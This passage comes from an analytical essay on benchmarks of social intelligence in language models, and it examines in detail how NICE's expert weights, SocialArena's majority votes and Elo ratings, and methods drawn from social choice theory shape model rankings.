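| Moral and ethical intelligence | 3% | 16 | 72% | 73% |

The consistency check removes experts who contradict themselves, but consistent judgements can still be wrong. The experts judged how important each dimension is. An index needs evidence that its scores predict how well a person or a model gets on with others, and nobody tested this for scores with these weights.

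Some of the dimensions also stretch the meaning of social intelligence. Self-consistency means keeping a stable personality and style of expression, and social responsibility includes guarding company and state secrets. An official could excel at both and still lack tact. The models had their largest leads over people on these two dimensions, which together make up 9% of the weighted score.

Overall, the models averaged 75.1% and the people 70.4%. The weights reduce the models' lead from 4.7 points to 3.8, mainly because the dimensions on which the models did especially well count for less.

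### What the weights change

Without the experts' weights, every item counts equally, so most dimensions make up about 9% of the score and morality, with 16 items, makes up 12%. The models rank in the same order with or without the weights: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

We can test how far this order depends on the weights by raising the experts' weight on Communication and shrinking the other ten weights in proportion. Each model's weighted score then depends on only two numbers, its Communication score and its weighted average on the other ten dimensions. GPT-5.5's weighted score is 76.0, of which Communication contributes 0.16 × 36.1, or 5.8 points. The other dimensions contribute 70.2 points with a total weight of 0.84, so GPT-5.5 averages 70.2 / 0.84, or 83.6, on them. Claude Opus 4.7 has a weighted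 score of 70.5 and a Communication score of 50.0, so it averages (70.5 − 0.16 × 50.0) / 0.84, or 74.4, on the other ten.

GPT-5.5 is therefore 9.2 points ahead on the other dimensions and 13.9 points behind on Communication. If Communication has weight w, the two models tie when

13.9 × w = 9.2 × (1 − w)

This gives w = 9.2 / (9.2 + 13.9), or about 40%, above which Claude scores higher. Gemini averages 85.6 on the other dimensions and 38.9 on Communication, so Claude scores higher than Gemini when w is above 11.2 / (11.2 + 11.1), or just over 50%.

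| Model | Communication | Other ten dimensions | Score at 16% (published) | Score at 40% | Score at 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.9 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 66.9 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.1 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 64.6 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.4 | 78.9 | 73.4 | 65.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 44.4 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.0 | 74.4 | 70.5 | 64.6 | 61.7 |

If Communication has a weight of 52%, Claude moves from last place to first, and GPT-5.5 falls from second place to last. Few people would give half the score to one dimension out of eleven, so this objection does little to undermine Claude's last place overall. But a company that wants a model for long conversations with customers might reasonably weight Communication at 40%, and would then have no reason to prefer GPT-5.5 to Claude.

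The order of the top two models is much less secure. Each model answered every item three times, and Gemini got 324 of its 411 answers right while GPT-5.5 got 323. With the experts' weights, this one-answer difference becomes a lead of 2.1 points, partly because morality, where GPT-5.5 is stronger, counts for less. GPT-5.5 would come first if morality counted for about 19% instead of 3%, which is still less than the weight the experts gave to social understanding.

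Stated weights also differ from effective weights here, as they do in SOTOPIA. Social understanding has a stated weight of 22% but accounts for 69% of the variance in the five models' weighted scores, because their results on it vary widely and closely follow the overall order. Communication has an effective weight of −24% because the models with higher overall scores tended to do worse on it, which narrows the gaps between their overall scores. These figures are based on only five models and could be quite different for another group.

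### Whether models are weak at communication

Qi and colleagues' main finding is that frontier models are consistently weak at Communication. It was the lowest score for all five models and the only dimension on which the study found that people reliably did better. The estimated gap was 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 17.

That interval treats the results as if they came from 15 models, but there were only five, each tested three times with settings that make a model choose its most likely answer. On Communication, a model got the same result for an item in all three runs 78% of the time, so the repeated runs added little information. Qi and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the failures are systematic, which is reasonable. But if each model counts once, a standard calculation gives an interval from 18 points behind people to 0.3 points ahead. With the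 same correction, the interval for the models' overall lead runs from about half a point to 9 points, so it only just excludes zero.

Neither calculation accounts for the choice of items. The dimension has 12 items, each worth about 8 points, so the gap amounts to roughly one item. With 11 dimensions to compare, one small difference in people's favour could easily be due to chance.

Qi and colleagues divide Communication into six narrower skills, but these share the same 12 items, so there is less evidence for each skill. In multi-turn communication, the models scored 52 points below people on average, but Claude answered every item correctly and Qwen answered none correctly. In nonverbal communication, Qwen and Gemini answered every item correctly, while Claude and GPT-5.5 answered none correctly. These results look more like disagreement over particular items than a shared weakness.

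One of the nonverbal items is about meeting somebody for the first time. All the models and people chose the same best response. Another response was to bow at 180 degrees, which 71% of the people ranked worst. Claude and GPT-5.5 always ranked it second. When asked why, GPT-5.5 interpreted the bow as politeness, while one of the people objected that nobody behaves like that. The gap reported for nonverbal communication, 24.8 points, is exactly what this item alone would produce if 10 of the 14 people and 7 of the 15 model runs got it right, so the finding may be based on a single item.

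The item also shows how much depends on the experts' answers. Four of the 14 people disagreed with the official order. Across all the Communication items, people matched it only 52% of the time, so either educated adults are poor at judging communication in their own language or some of the official answers are debatable. Before the test, 12 evaluators who had not written the items rated them from 1 to 5 for reliability, which included clear wording and accurate answers. Communication averaged 4.0, a respectable rating but the lowest of the 11 dimensions, so unclear items may explain part of the low scores.

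NICE is also tied to one culture. Qi and colleagues wrote the items for Chinese settings and acknowledge that some of the norms may not apply elsewhere. A model that learned social conventions mainly from English text could lose points for following them, and its low score would not show that it communicates badly in English.

### How SocialArena collects votes

Unlike NICE, where the models choose among responses somebody else wrote, SocialArena has them write their own. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Tsinghua University had 15 models continue conversations in 5,702 fictional scenarios and collected 17,676 human votes on the results.

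To cover many kinds of social life, they classified scenarios in six ways:

- whether the model plays a character in a realistic scene or entertains a user in a story
- whether two people or a larger group take part
- which of five kinds of relationship they have, such as family, boss and employee, or strangers
- whether their interests conflict, align or threaten to leave everyone worse off
- which of five needs is at stake, such as safety or belonging
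- whether the occasion is formal

These categories allow 600 combinations (2 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 2). A language model wrote scenarios for them, using random keywords from old books to avoid repetition. Human reviewers then removed unsuitable scenarios.

In one scenario, Alex and Jamie used to work together. Alex left to start a company, which has just raised money, while Jamie stayed and now faces a reorganisation. They meet in a café, where Jamie mentions working three weekends in a row and answering emails at two in the morning. The model has to write what Alex says next. It also writes what Alex thinks about both characters' emotions, intentions, beliefs and so on.

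Annotators then compare two models' versions without knowing which model wrote each one. They can prefer either version, or rate both as good or both as poor. They judge the thoughts and the final behaviour separately and have to explain their choices.

The annotators' guidelines warn against compromises that make a character look weak in the long run, and against sympathising with someone who has cheated or stolen. An annotator who would forgive Alex for being evasive may therefore have to vote against their own judgment. These rules make the votes more consistent, but they also build one view of good conduct into the ranking.

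The choice of scenarios also contains hidden weights. The five kinds of relationship were equally likely to be selected, although most people spend more time with family and colleagues than with strangers. Wang and colleagues also rejected realistic scenes that had no pressure to act or nothing important at stake. SocialArena therefore measures social intelligence more in tense moments than in the small talk that fills much of ordinary life.

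### Majority rule

At least three annotators judged each pair of replies, and the majority decided. If all three disagreed, Wang and colleagues discarded the result.

| Agreement among three annotators | Observed | Choosing labels at random |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 39% | 6% |
| Two agree | 53% | 56% |
| None agree | 8% | 38% |

These figures imply that any two annotators agreed about 57% of the time. If they had chosen at random but used each label as often as they actually did, they would have agreed about 36% of the time. This is higher than the 25% expected from choosing evenly among four labels, because annotators preferred one of the two replies in 83% of votes and seldom called a tie. The annotators share some idea of what makes a good reply, but they often disagree about particular replies.

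Majority rule hides much of this disagreement, because a 2–1 vote counts the same as a unanimous one, and more than half of the decisions that counted were 2–1. Majority rule also exaggerates differences between models. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of preferring model A, and ties never occur, the chance that at least two of three prefer A is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. Using more annotators would raise this figure further, even though the models' replies would be the same.

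People were still much better judges than language models in this setting. On a sample of 152 comparisons, a single annotator matched the experts' agreed label 84% of the time, while four model judges matched it 43% to 45% of the time.

### From votes to Elo ratings

SocialArena, like the Concordia contest, uses Elo ratings, which are named after the chess master Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

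E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. With equal ratings, the expected score is 0.5. If A leads by 100 points, A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64, and a 200-point lead gives 0.76. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1.

After each match, the system adjusts the ratings in proportion to the surprise:

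new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K determines how fast ratings change. With K = 32, a player with a 100-point lead gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 12 points, for a win and drops about 20 for a loss. Because each change depends on the players' current ratings, the same results in a different order can give slightly different final ratings. Many leaderboards avoid this by fitting all the results at once with the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make the observed results most likely.

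Majority voting also widens Elo leads. If individual annotators prefer A 60% of the time, the formula gives A a lead of 70 points. After majority voting, A wins 65% of the time, and the lead becomes 106 points.

An Elo rating measures a model only relative to other models, so adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged. If "both good" and "both poor" each count as a draw, two models that always fail together get the same ratings as two that always succeed together. SocialArena has no human players, so its ratings cannot show whether any model writes better replies than a person would. Like any single scale, they also cannot represent a cycle in which model A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

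GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 came top with similar ratings. The votes provide fewer than 800 comparisons per model, so the rating of a model near the middle of the table has a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way. Small differences in rating may therefore be due to chance.

A close ranking can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a popular site where anyone can compare models. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in 100,000, changed the top model. The researchers chose those votes for maximum effect, so a random loss of votes would do far less damage. A ranking based on expert annotators and carefully constructed questions was more robust, which is encouraging for SocialArena, but the researchers did not test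 SocialArena itself.

Reply length and order, two common sources of bias, do not seem to have affected the votes much. The winning reply was longer in only 51% of comparisons, and annotators preferred the second reply slightly more often than the first (44% to 39%).

The ranking is already out of date. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025 and the tested version of Qwen3-Max from January 2026. The research group Epoch AI lists later versions of two of the models, Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) and GLM-5.2 (June 2026). NICE's five models also have successors, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

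### The gap between understanding and acting

Wang and colleagues report that models understand social situations much better than they act in them. Their evidence comes from the annotators' written comments, which a language model split into 51,203 separate judgements. The researchers then grouped these into 100 categories. Six of the ten most frequent categories concerned behaviour, such as whether a reply solves the problem or calms a conflict, and most of the comments in those six were negative.

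The count is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 100 categories, 60 concern behaviour, 21 concern understanding other minds and 19 concern playing a role. If frequency were unrelated to type, we would expect six of the top ten to be about behaviour. The comments on understanding were also mostly negative, and some categories are hard to place, such as whether a reply soothes someone's feelings, which counts as understanding.

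Annotators may also write more about behaviour because a clumsy remark is easier to describe than a wrong inference, not because models do worse at it. The separate votes on thoughts and behaviour could provide a better test. If annotators called both models' behaviour poor much more often than both models' thoughts, that would support the claim.

*PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark from October 2026, gives different results. It uses 200 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In the behavioural task, the test taker sees two replies to a post and picks the one that persuaded the post's author. In the cognitive task, the test taker predicts the belief, emotion or intention that the author will express next, choosing from four options.

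| | Best model | Best of three people | Average of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the persuasive reply | 76% | 75% | 60% |
| Predicting beliefs | 83% | 85% | 70% |
| Predicting emotions | 59% | 65% | 60% |
| Predicting intentions | 80.5% | 85% | 72.5% |

Models do slightly better than the best person at the behavioural task and slightly worse at understanding, the reverse of what SocialArena suggests. But each person judged only 20 pairs of replies, so one answer changes a person's score by 5 points. It is also easier to pick a persuasive reply without social skill than to write one, because the persuasive replies were 56% longer on average.

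The raw percentages in the two tasks are not comparable, because guessing gets 50% with two options and 25% with four. A common correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides the result by the difference between 100% and the guessing rate. After this correction, the best model scores 52% on persuasive replies and 77% on beliefs, while the best person scores 50% and 80%. Both do worse at acting than at understanding, and the gap is slightly wider for the person. Models may therefore do worse at acting because the behavioural task is harder for everyone. To show a weakness specific to models, SocialArena would need people to write some of the replies.

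### Rankings that change with the setting

SocialArena's evidence that rankings depend on the social setting is better. Wang and colleagues ranked the models separately for settings such as family, friendship, romance and conflict, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 15 models there are 105 pairs, so if two rankings agree on 84 and disagree on 21, tau is (84 − 21) / 105, or 0.6.

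Two rankings can differ just because each rests on few votes. To check for this, Wang and colleagues randomly split the scenarios for each setting in half and compared the rankings from the two halves. For family, friendship, romance, conflict and several other settings, the halves agreed well, but the rankings for different settings agreed much less, so the differences between settings are unlikely to be noise. Workplace, neighbour and business scenes gave rankings similar to those for conflict, probably because many of them contained a conflict.

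Games show the same pattern. In SocialGym, He and colleagues found that the very small Qwen3-1.7B came last of ten models overall but first in three games, including one about smuggling goods past an inspector. Gemma 3 4B came third in bluffing games, while the much larger Gemma 3 27B came last.

An overall rating therefore depends on the mix of settings, much as NICE's total depends on its weights. Someone choosing a model to handle complaints should use the conflict ranking rather than the total.

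### Whether social intelligence is separate from problem solving

Wang and colleagues also conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem solving, or almost unrelated to it. They base this on pairs of models that perform about equally well in science, coding and agent tasks but very differently in SocialArena. In the two pairs they name, Qwen3.5-397B ranked well below Qwen3-Max, and GLM-5 ranked well below Claude Sonnet 4.5.

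Two abilities can be closely related even if a few pairs of models are mismatched. If the abilities correlate at 0.8, which is high, about a fifth of all pairs will still be in opposite orders on the two scales, or around 21 of the 105 pairs among 15 models. Models that score nearly the same on one scale are especially likely to be apart on the other. SocialArena's ranking also gives some reason to expect a correlation, because smaller models, which are usually worse at solving problems, came last.

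He and colleagues found that the overall ratings of the ten models in SocialGym correlated at 0.79 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was 0.81 for games in which players have to find hidden opponents, 0.56 for simple strategic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and −0.05 for economic games such as bargaining. With only ten models, these estimates are rough, and the plausible range for the overall correlation is about 0.3 to 0.95. The group also included several very small models, and such a wide range of ability tends to raise correlations. The correlation could be much weaker among the best models alone.

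The results resemble those from early tests of people, where the overlap between social and academic intelligence depended heavily on the kind of social test. To support their claim, Wang and colleagues would need to correlate their ratings with problem-solving scores across all 15 models, preferably separately for each social setting.

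## What the combined scores have in common and where they differ

The table compares the nine main measures. All but the theory-of-mind battery end in a single number.

| Measure | Who gets the score | On what | Among which partners | How the scores combine | Evidence for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington test | People | Five subtests, mostly written | None | Added into one total | High reliability, but a correlation of 0.69 with academic tests |
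| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Apes and young children | Six social tasks | A human experimenter | Average of three scales | A clear lead for children, but no general social ability in apes |
| Collective intelligence (c) | Groups of people | Varied group tasks | The group's own members | Weights from factor analysis | Modest prediction of other tasks |
| Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's definition | Any agent | Rewards in games | Every line-up in a chosen population | Weighted average | A direct link to the definition, but no valid game among the five they checked |
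| Melting Pot | Game-playing programs | Rewards in games | Unfamiliar trained agents | Average of rescaled returns | A real test with strangers, but one that can reward exploiting them |
| Theory-of-mind battery | Language models and people | Five written tests | None | Five separate scores | Human-level results, but doubtful invariance |
| SOTOPIA | Language models and people | Seven ratings of a conversation | One other speaker | Plain average | Good agreement between model and human judges on goals, poor on secrets |
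| NICE | Language models and people | 137 ranking items | None | Experts' weights | Expert review, but no check against real outcomes |
| SocialArena | Language models | Written replies | Fictional characters | Elo ratings from majority votes | Moderate agreement among voters, and rankings that vary with the setting |

Only collective intelligence, the formal definition, Melting Pot and SOTOPIA put the test taker among others who can respond freely. Most of the combined scores are some kind of average, with weights chosen in advance. The weights for collective intelligence instead reflect what the tasks share, which may not be what matters most in a group.

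### When no choice of weights can change a ranking

People who disagree about weights can still agree on a ranking if one system dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The gap between two weighted averages is the sum of the gaps on each dimension, each multiplied by its weight, so the dominant system comes out ahead with any positive weights. If neither dominates and their profiles differ, each leads on some dimension, and a tester could put either one first by giving nearly all the weight to a dimension where it leads.

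In the 2007 primate study, children scored higher than chimpanzees on all three social scales, so reweighting the scales can shrink their lead but never reverse it. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4 scored at least as high as MPT-30b on every dimension except keeping secrets, where its average was 0.07 lower. With equal weights on the other six dimensions, secrets would need a weight of more than 96% to put MPT-30b ahead, so the ranking is secure for practical purposes. Testers can report the weight at which the ranking flips for any close pair, as in the example with Communication on NICE.

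Dominance becomes rare as the number of dimensions grows. If two systems were equally able and their results on each dimension were independent, one would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three dimensions, but only once in 1,024 times with NICE's eleven. Dominance is more common when the dimensions are correlated. Wang and colleagues found that no model in SocialArena led on every dimension, so which model ranks first depends on how the dimensions are combined. Merging several tasks into one scale makes dominance more likely, partly because it hides the tasks on which the lower-scoring system did better.

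### Arithmetic and geometric means

Even with equal weights, which of two systems ranks higher can depend on the type of average. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product.

| | Understanding others | Acting well | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
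| System B | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.57 |

With the arithmetic mean, a strength makes up for an equal weakness elsewhere. Raising either of system A's scores by 0.1 raises its average by 0.05. The geometric mean rises more when the same improvement is made to A's lower score. Raising that score to 0.4 gives 0.60, while raising the higher score to 1.0 gives 0.55. If either score is zero, the geometric mean is also zero.

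The choice between the geometric and arithmetic mean depends on whether one ability can make up for a lack of another. A mediator who understands both sides perfectly but cannot speak to either will settle nothing, so the geometric mean is a better fit. If a colleague can do the talking, the arithmetic mean is more suitable. The measurement layouts used with Melting Pot multiply abilities, as the geometric mean does. Testers could check which mean predicts results better, but most just add the scores.

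Both means also make assumptions about the scales. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) distinguishes three types. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as first, second and third. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so it makes sense to say one thing is twice as long as another.

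The geometric mean needs a true zero. If a tester added 0.5 to both systems' scores for acting well, the geometric means would become 0.85 for A and 0.79 for B, and A would lead. The arithmetic mean would still put A first, but it needs comparable units. If the tester instead doubled both scores for acting well, the arithmetic means would become 0.75 for A and 0.85 for B, and B would lead. SOTOPIA's scales start at 0, −5 or −10, so a geometric mean of its ratings would make sense only after someone chose new zeros.

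The dimensions of one concept may also be measured on different types of scale. Hedden and Nebel describe two obvious remedies. Treating every dimension only as a ranking discards information, and turning rankings into numbers, for example by counting how many others each system beats, is arbitrary. The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that no method of combining such scales meets all of a set of plausible conditions. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too strict a view of measurement. Their argument allows for an overall score of social intelligence, but they do not recommend a particular method, so testers still have to justify the one they use.

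### Arrow's theorem

A tester who distrusts the scales could use only the order of the systems on each task. Each task is then like a voter, and each system like a candidate. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks, shown here before and after a fourth model is added.

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after D joins |
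|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Suppose three models, A, B and C, take nine tasks, and each pair is ranked by which model wins on more tasks. A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so there is no overall order. Adding up each model's wins against the others avoids this cycle, and A and B tie with 10 each while C has 7. But adding a fourth model, D, can break the tie. If B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on six, B has 19 wins and A has 16, even though the order of A, B and C on each task is the same as before.

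The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some such fault. The theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states it, concerns a fixed, finite set of voters and more than two alternatives. Each voter ranks all the alternatives, possibly with ties. No rule for deriving a collective preference from these rankings satisfies all five of the following conditions:

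- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the result puts x strictly above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose every strict preference appears in the result, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.

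Majority voting violates social ordering, and counting wins violates independence. Arrow stated his theorem for a fixed set of alternatives whose rankings change. Zhang and Hardt restate it for lists of models that can grow, which is closer to how a leaderboard works.

The theorem applies when a tester has at least three systems, uses only their rankings on each task, and wants a rule that works for any possible results. A tester who already has the results may find that they contain no cycle. Tasks, unlike voters, also rarely disagree in every possible way. A model that does well on one test of false beliefs will probably do well on another, so a rule does not have to work for every combination of rankings.

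### Why measured scores can escape

The theorem does not directly limit averages of measured scores, such as those of SOTOPIA and NICE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen took Arrow's result to show that rankings alone contain too little information for good collective decisions. But Sen also showed that numbers must be comparable between voters, or here between tasks, so that the tester can say how large a gain on one task makes up for a given loss on another.

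Using grades, such as "good" or "poor", also avoids the problem. Ranking systems by their median grade satisfies all five conditions, once these are adapted to grades. But the graders must mean the same thing by each grade. Morreau, in *Grading in Groups*, argues that combined grades often fail to reflect the graders' opinion unless everyone is known to use the same thresholds. A similar problem arises across dimensions in SOTOPIA, where a judge's 7 for achieving a goal and 7 for seeming believable need not be equally good.

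Melting Pot's rescaling makes scores comparable, but it can bring back the problem with irrelevant alternatives, because the worst and best agents set the scale. Suppose the worst and best returns in each of two scenarios are 0 and 100. Agent A gets 60 and 40, and agent B gets 40 and 55, so their rescaled averages are 0.50 and 0.475. If a new agent gets 200 in the first scenario, A's average falls to 0.35 and B's to 0.375, so B overtakes A although neither has played another game. Fixing the reference agents in advance prevents this, but the choice of those agents then implicitly sets how much weight each scenario gets.

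### What happens when researchers use voting methods

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) deliberately treat evaluation as an election, because rankings can be combined without making the scales comparable. They compared nine voting methods. Eight programs finished in a different order on each of 54 Atari games, but all nine methods ranked the same program first. The choice of voting method therefore matters less when there is a clear winner.

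They also found faults in Elo ratings, which SocialArena uses. In an imaginary contest with five events, C beats each of its two rivals, A and B, in three events, but A beats B in four. A and C each win six of their ten comparisons, so Elo rates them equally, although C wins both of its matchups. Near-copies of a system can also distort the ratings. In another example, A beats C 90% of the time, but after ten copies of a middling agent join, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time. This matters for language models because developers often enter several similar versions.

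Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, a method that gives each system a probability. It chooses the probabilities so that no other set would beat them on average in the tasks' votes. A system that beats every other gets 100%. In the example with nine tasks, A gets 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9, and these figures stay the same when D joins. The method avoids Arrow's result by not requiring a ranking. It is a sensible way to pick a winner, but A's 5/9 and B's 1/9 do not mean that A has five times B's social ability.

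The most relevant test used the game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. Lanctot and colleagues had records of 31,049 games between people. They ranked the players on most of the games, used the rankings to predict the finishing order in 3,000 others, and repeated this with 50 different splits. Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals a player beats more often than not, made fewer errors than Elo, as did counting how often a player finished in the top two or three. The Borda count, which awards points for each place, made more errors than Elo. Voting methods therefore don't always predict better than Elo, and testers can use held-out games to choose a method.

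Zhang and Hardt examined 18 benchmarks and found that the more the models' rankings differed from task to task, the more easily the overall ranking changed. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on a task much as a lower weight would. In the OpenLLM benchmark, where rankings differ a great deal between tasks, this could reverse the order of 54% of model pairs. They searched for the most damaging changes and allowed nearly all of a task's answers to become random. When they kept at least half of every task's answers, the figure was 13%.

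Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. If the systems rank in the same order on every task, the leading system stays first whatever the weights. The ranking from a social test that covers bargaining, comforting and teaching should be less stable than the ranking from a test that repeats one kind of question, and that instability is a reason to publish the results for each task separately.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for conditions under which majority voting works. One is that the models can be arranged along a line, for example by size, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Majority voting then always gives a consistent order if the number of measures is odd. They tested this on a benchmark of 57 academic subjects, using accuracy and efficiency measures as voters. Majority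 voting gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three accuracy measures and 81% with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures.

None of these measures were social, but the pattern probably holds for social ones too. Several false-belief tests should combine easily, while tact, honesty and success in bargaining may conflict. When a cycle appears, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group in which every model beats all those outside it.

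### Whether a common factor would be social

Language models vary greatly in general capability, so their scores on many social tests could rise and fall together even if the tests didn't share a social ability. In an early study of this variation, Ilić and Gignac (2024) named the common factor in models' scores "artificial general ability". Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* later analyzed 156 models and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. A typical pair of those benchmarks therefore correlates at about 0.75, compared with 0.28 for the tasks in the first study of collective intelligence.

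Neither analysis was designed to find a social ability, but both show why one would be hard to distinguish from general ability. Strong models do better on most tasks, so a social test added to these benchmarks would probably have a high loading too, but that would not mean the factor is social.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies often reflects model size. Size alone can make unrelated tests look related. Suppose a social test and a coding test both correlate with size at 0.8, and their correlation with each other is 0.7. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the tests would be (0.7 − 0.8²) / (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.17. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some measurement error. It removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than an ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted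 results on new benchmarks better than a statistical model based on the usual relation between size and performance.

Larger models may really understand people better, and correcting for size removes that improvement too. The corrected correlation therefore shows whether models of equal size differ in a shared ability, but not whether the advantage of larger models is real.

Shared training data is harder to deal with. If one developer trains all its models on many stories about mistaken beliefs, they may all do well on several theory-of-mind tests, and a factor could reflect this choice of data. A better test is to leave out a whole family of models and check whether a pattern found in the other families predicts its scores.

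*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models from 23 families on 13 tasks from psychology, in five groups. The social group contained a false-belief test and a test of recursive mindreading, which asks about chains of mental states. The models' scores shared two dimensions, and the first was closely tied to model size. But larger models were not consistently closer to people, so this dimension does not measure how humanlike a model is.

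Hou and colleagues then predicted each family's score on a task from the main dimension of the other 12 tasks, and checked whether the remaining tasks in the same group improved the prediction. They compared the psychologists' five groups with all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes. The psychologists' groups had no reliable advantage over random ones, so knowing that two tasks both belong to "social reasoning" or "working memory" did not help much in predicting models' scores.

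This is evidence against assuming that human categories apply to models, but weak evidence against a social ability. The social group had only two tasks, both made up of questions about written stories, and the test covered all five groups together. None of the tasks required a model to negotiate or cooperate. SocialGym's results for keeping secrets hint at an ability separate from general knowledge, but they come from only ten models.

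A convincing study would apply Campbell and Fiske's design to many models, with stories, conversations and games as the test formats. Scores on the social tests would have to correlate with one another after controlling for model size and general capability, and the pattern would have to hold in model families left out of the analysis.

### A single score or an ability profile

A single score is useful when somebody has to choose. A company that can deploy only one model must decide how much weight to give tact relative to success in bargaining, and an explicit formula lets others check that decision. A single score also makes it easy to track progress between versions, as long as the tasks, partners and judges stay the same. It is easier to communicate than eleven numbers and usually more precise. If a model gets about 75% on NICE, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for all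 137 items, but about 12 points for a dimension with 12 items.

Qi and colleagues object that overall scores show how much models get right but not where they fall short. A developer who knows only that a model scored 71% can't tell what to fix. Different users also need different weights, and they can apply their own only if researchers publish the separate scores, which can't be recovered from a composite.

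Profiles also need evidence that their labels describe abilities that appear in other tests. The results from *CogBattery* suggest that labels such as "communication" may not predict much in language models. When a profile has many imprecise scores, readers may also mistake chance differences for strengths and weaknesses. Testers can avoid this by reporting margins of error and merging dimensions that they cannot tell apart.

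The case for publishing profiles is stronger because they keep information that a composite discards. People who need one number can choose weights for their own purpose and report how much those weights could change before the ranking did. Some requirements should serve as cutoffs instead of counting toward the average. For example, a hospital choosing a model to talk to patients could first reject every model that reveals private information too often, then rank the rest by how well they explain a diagnosis.
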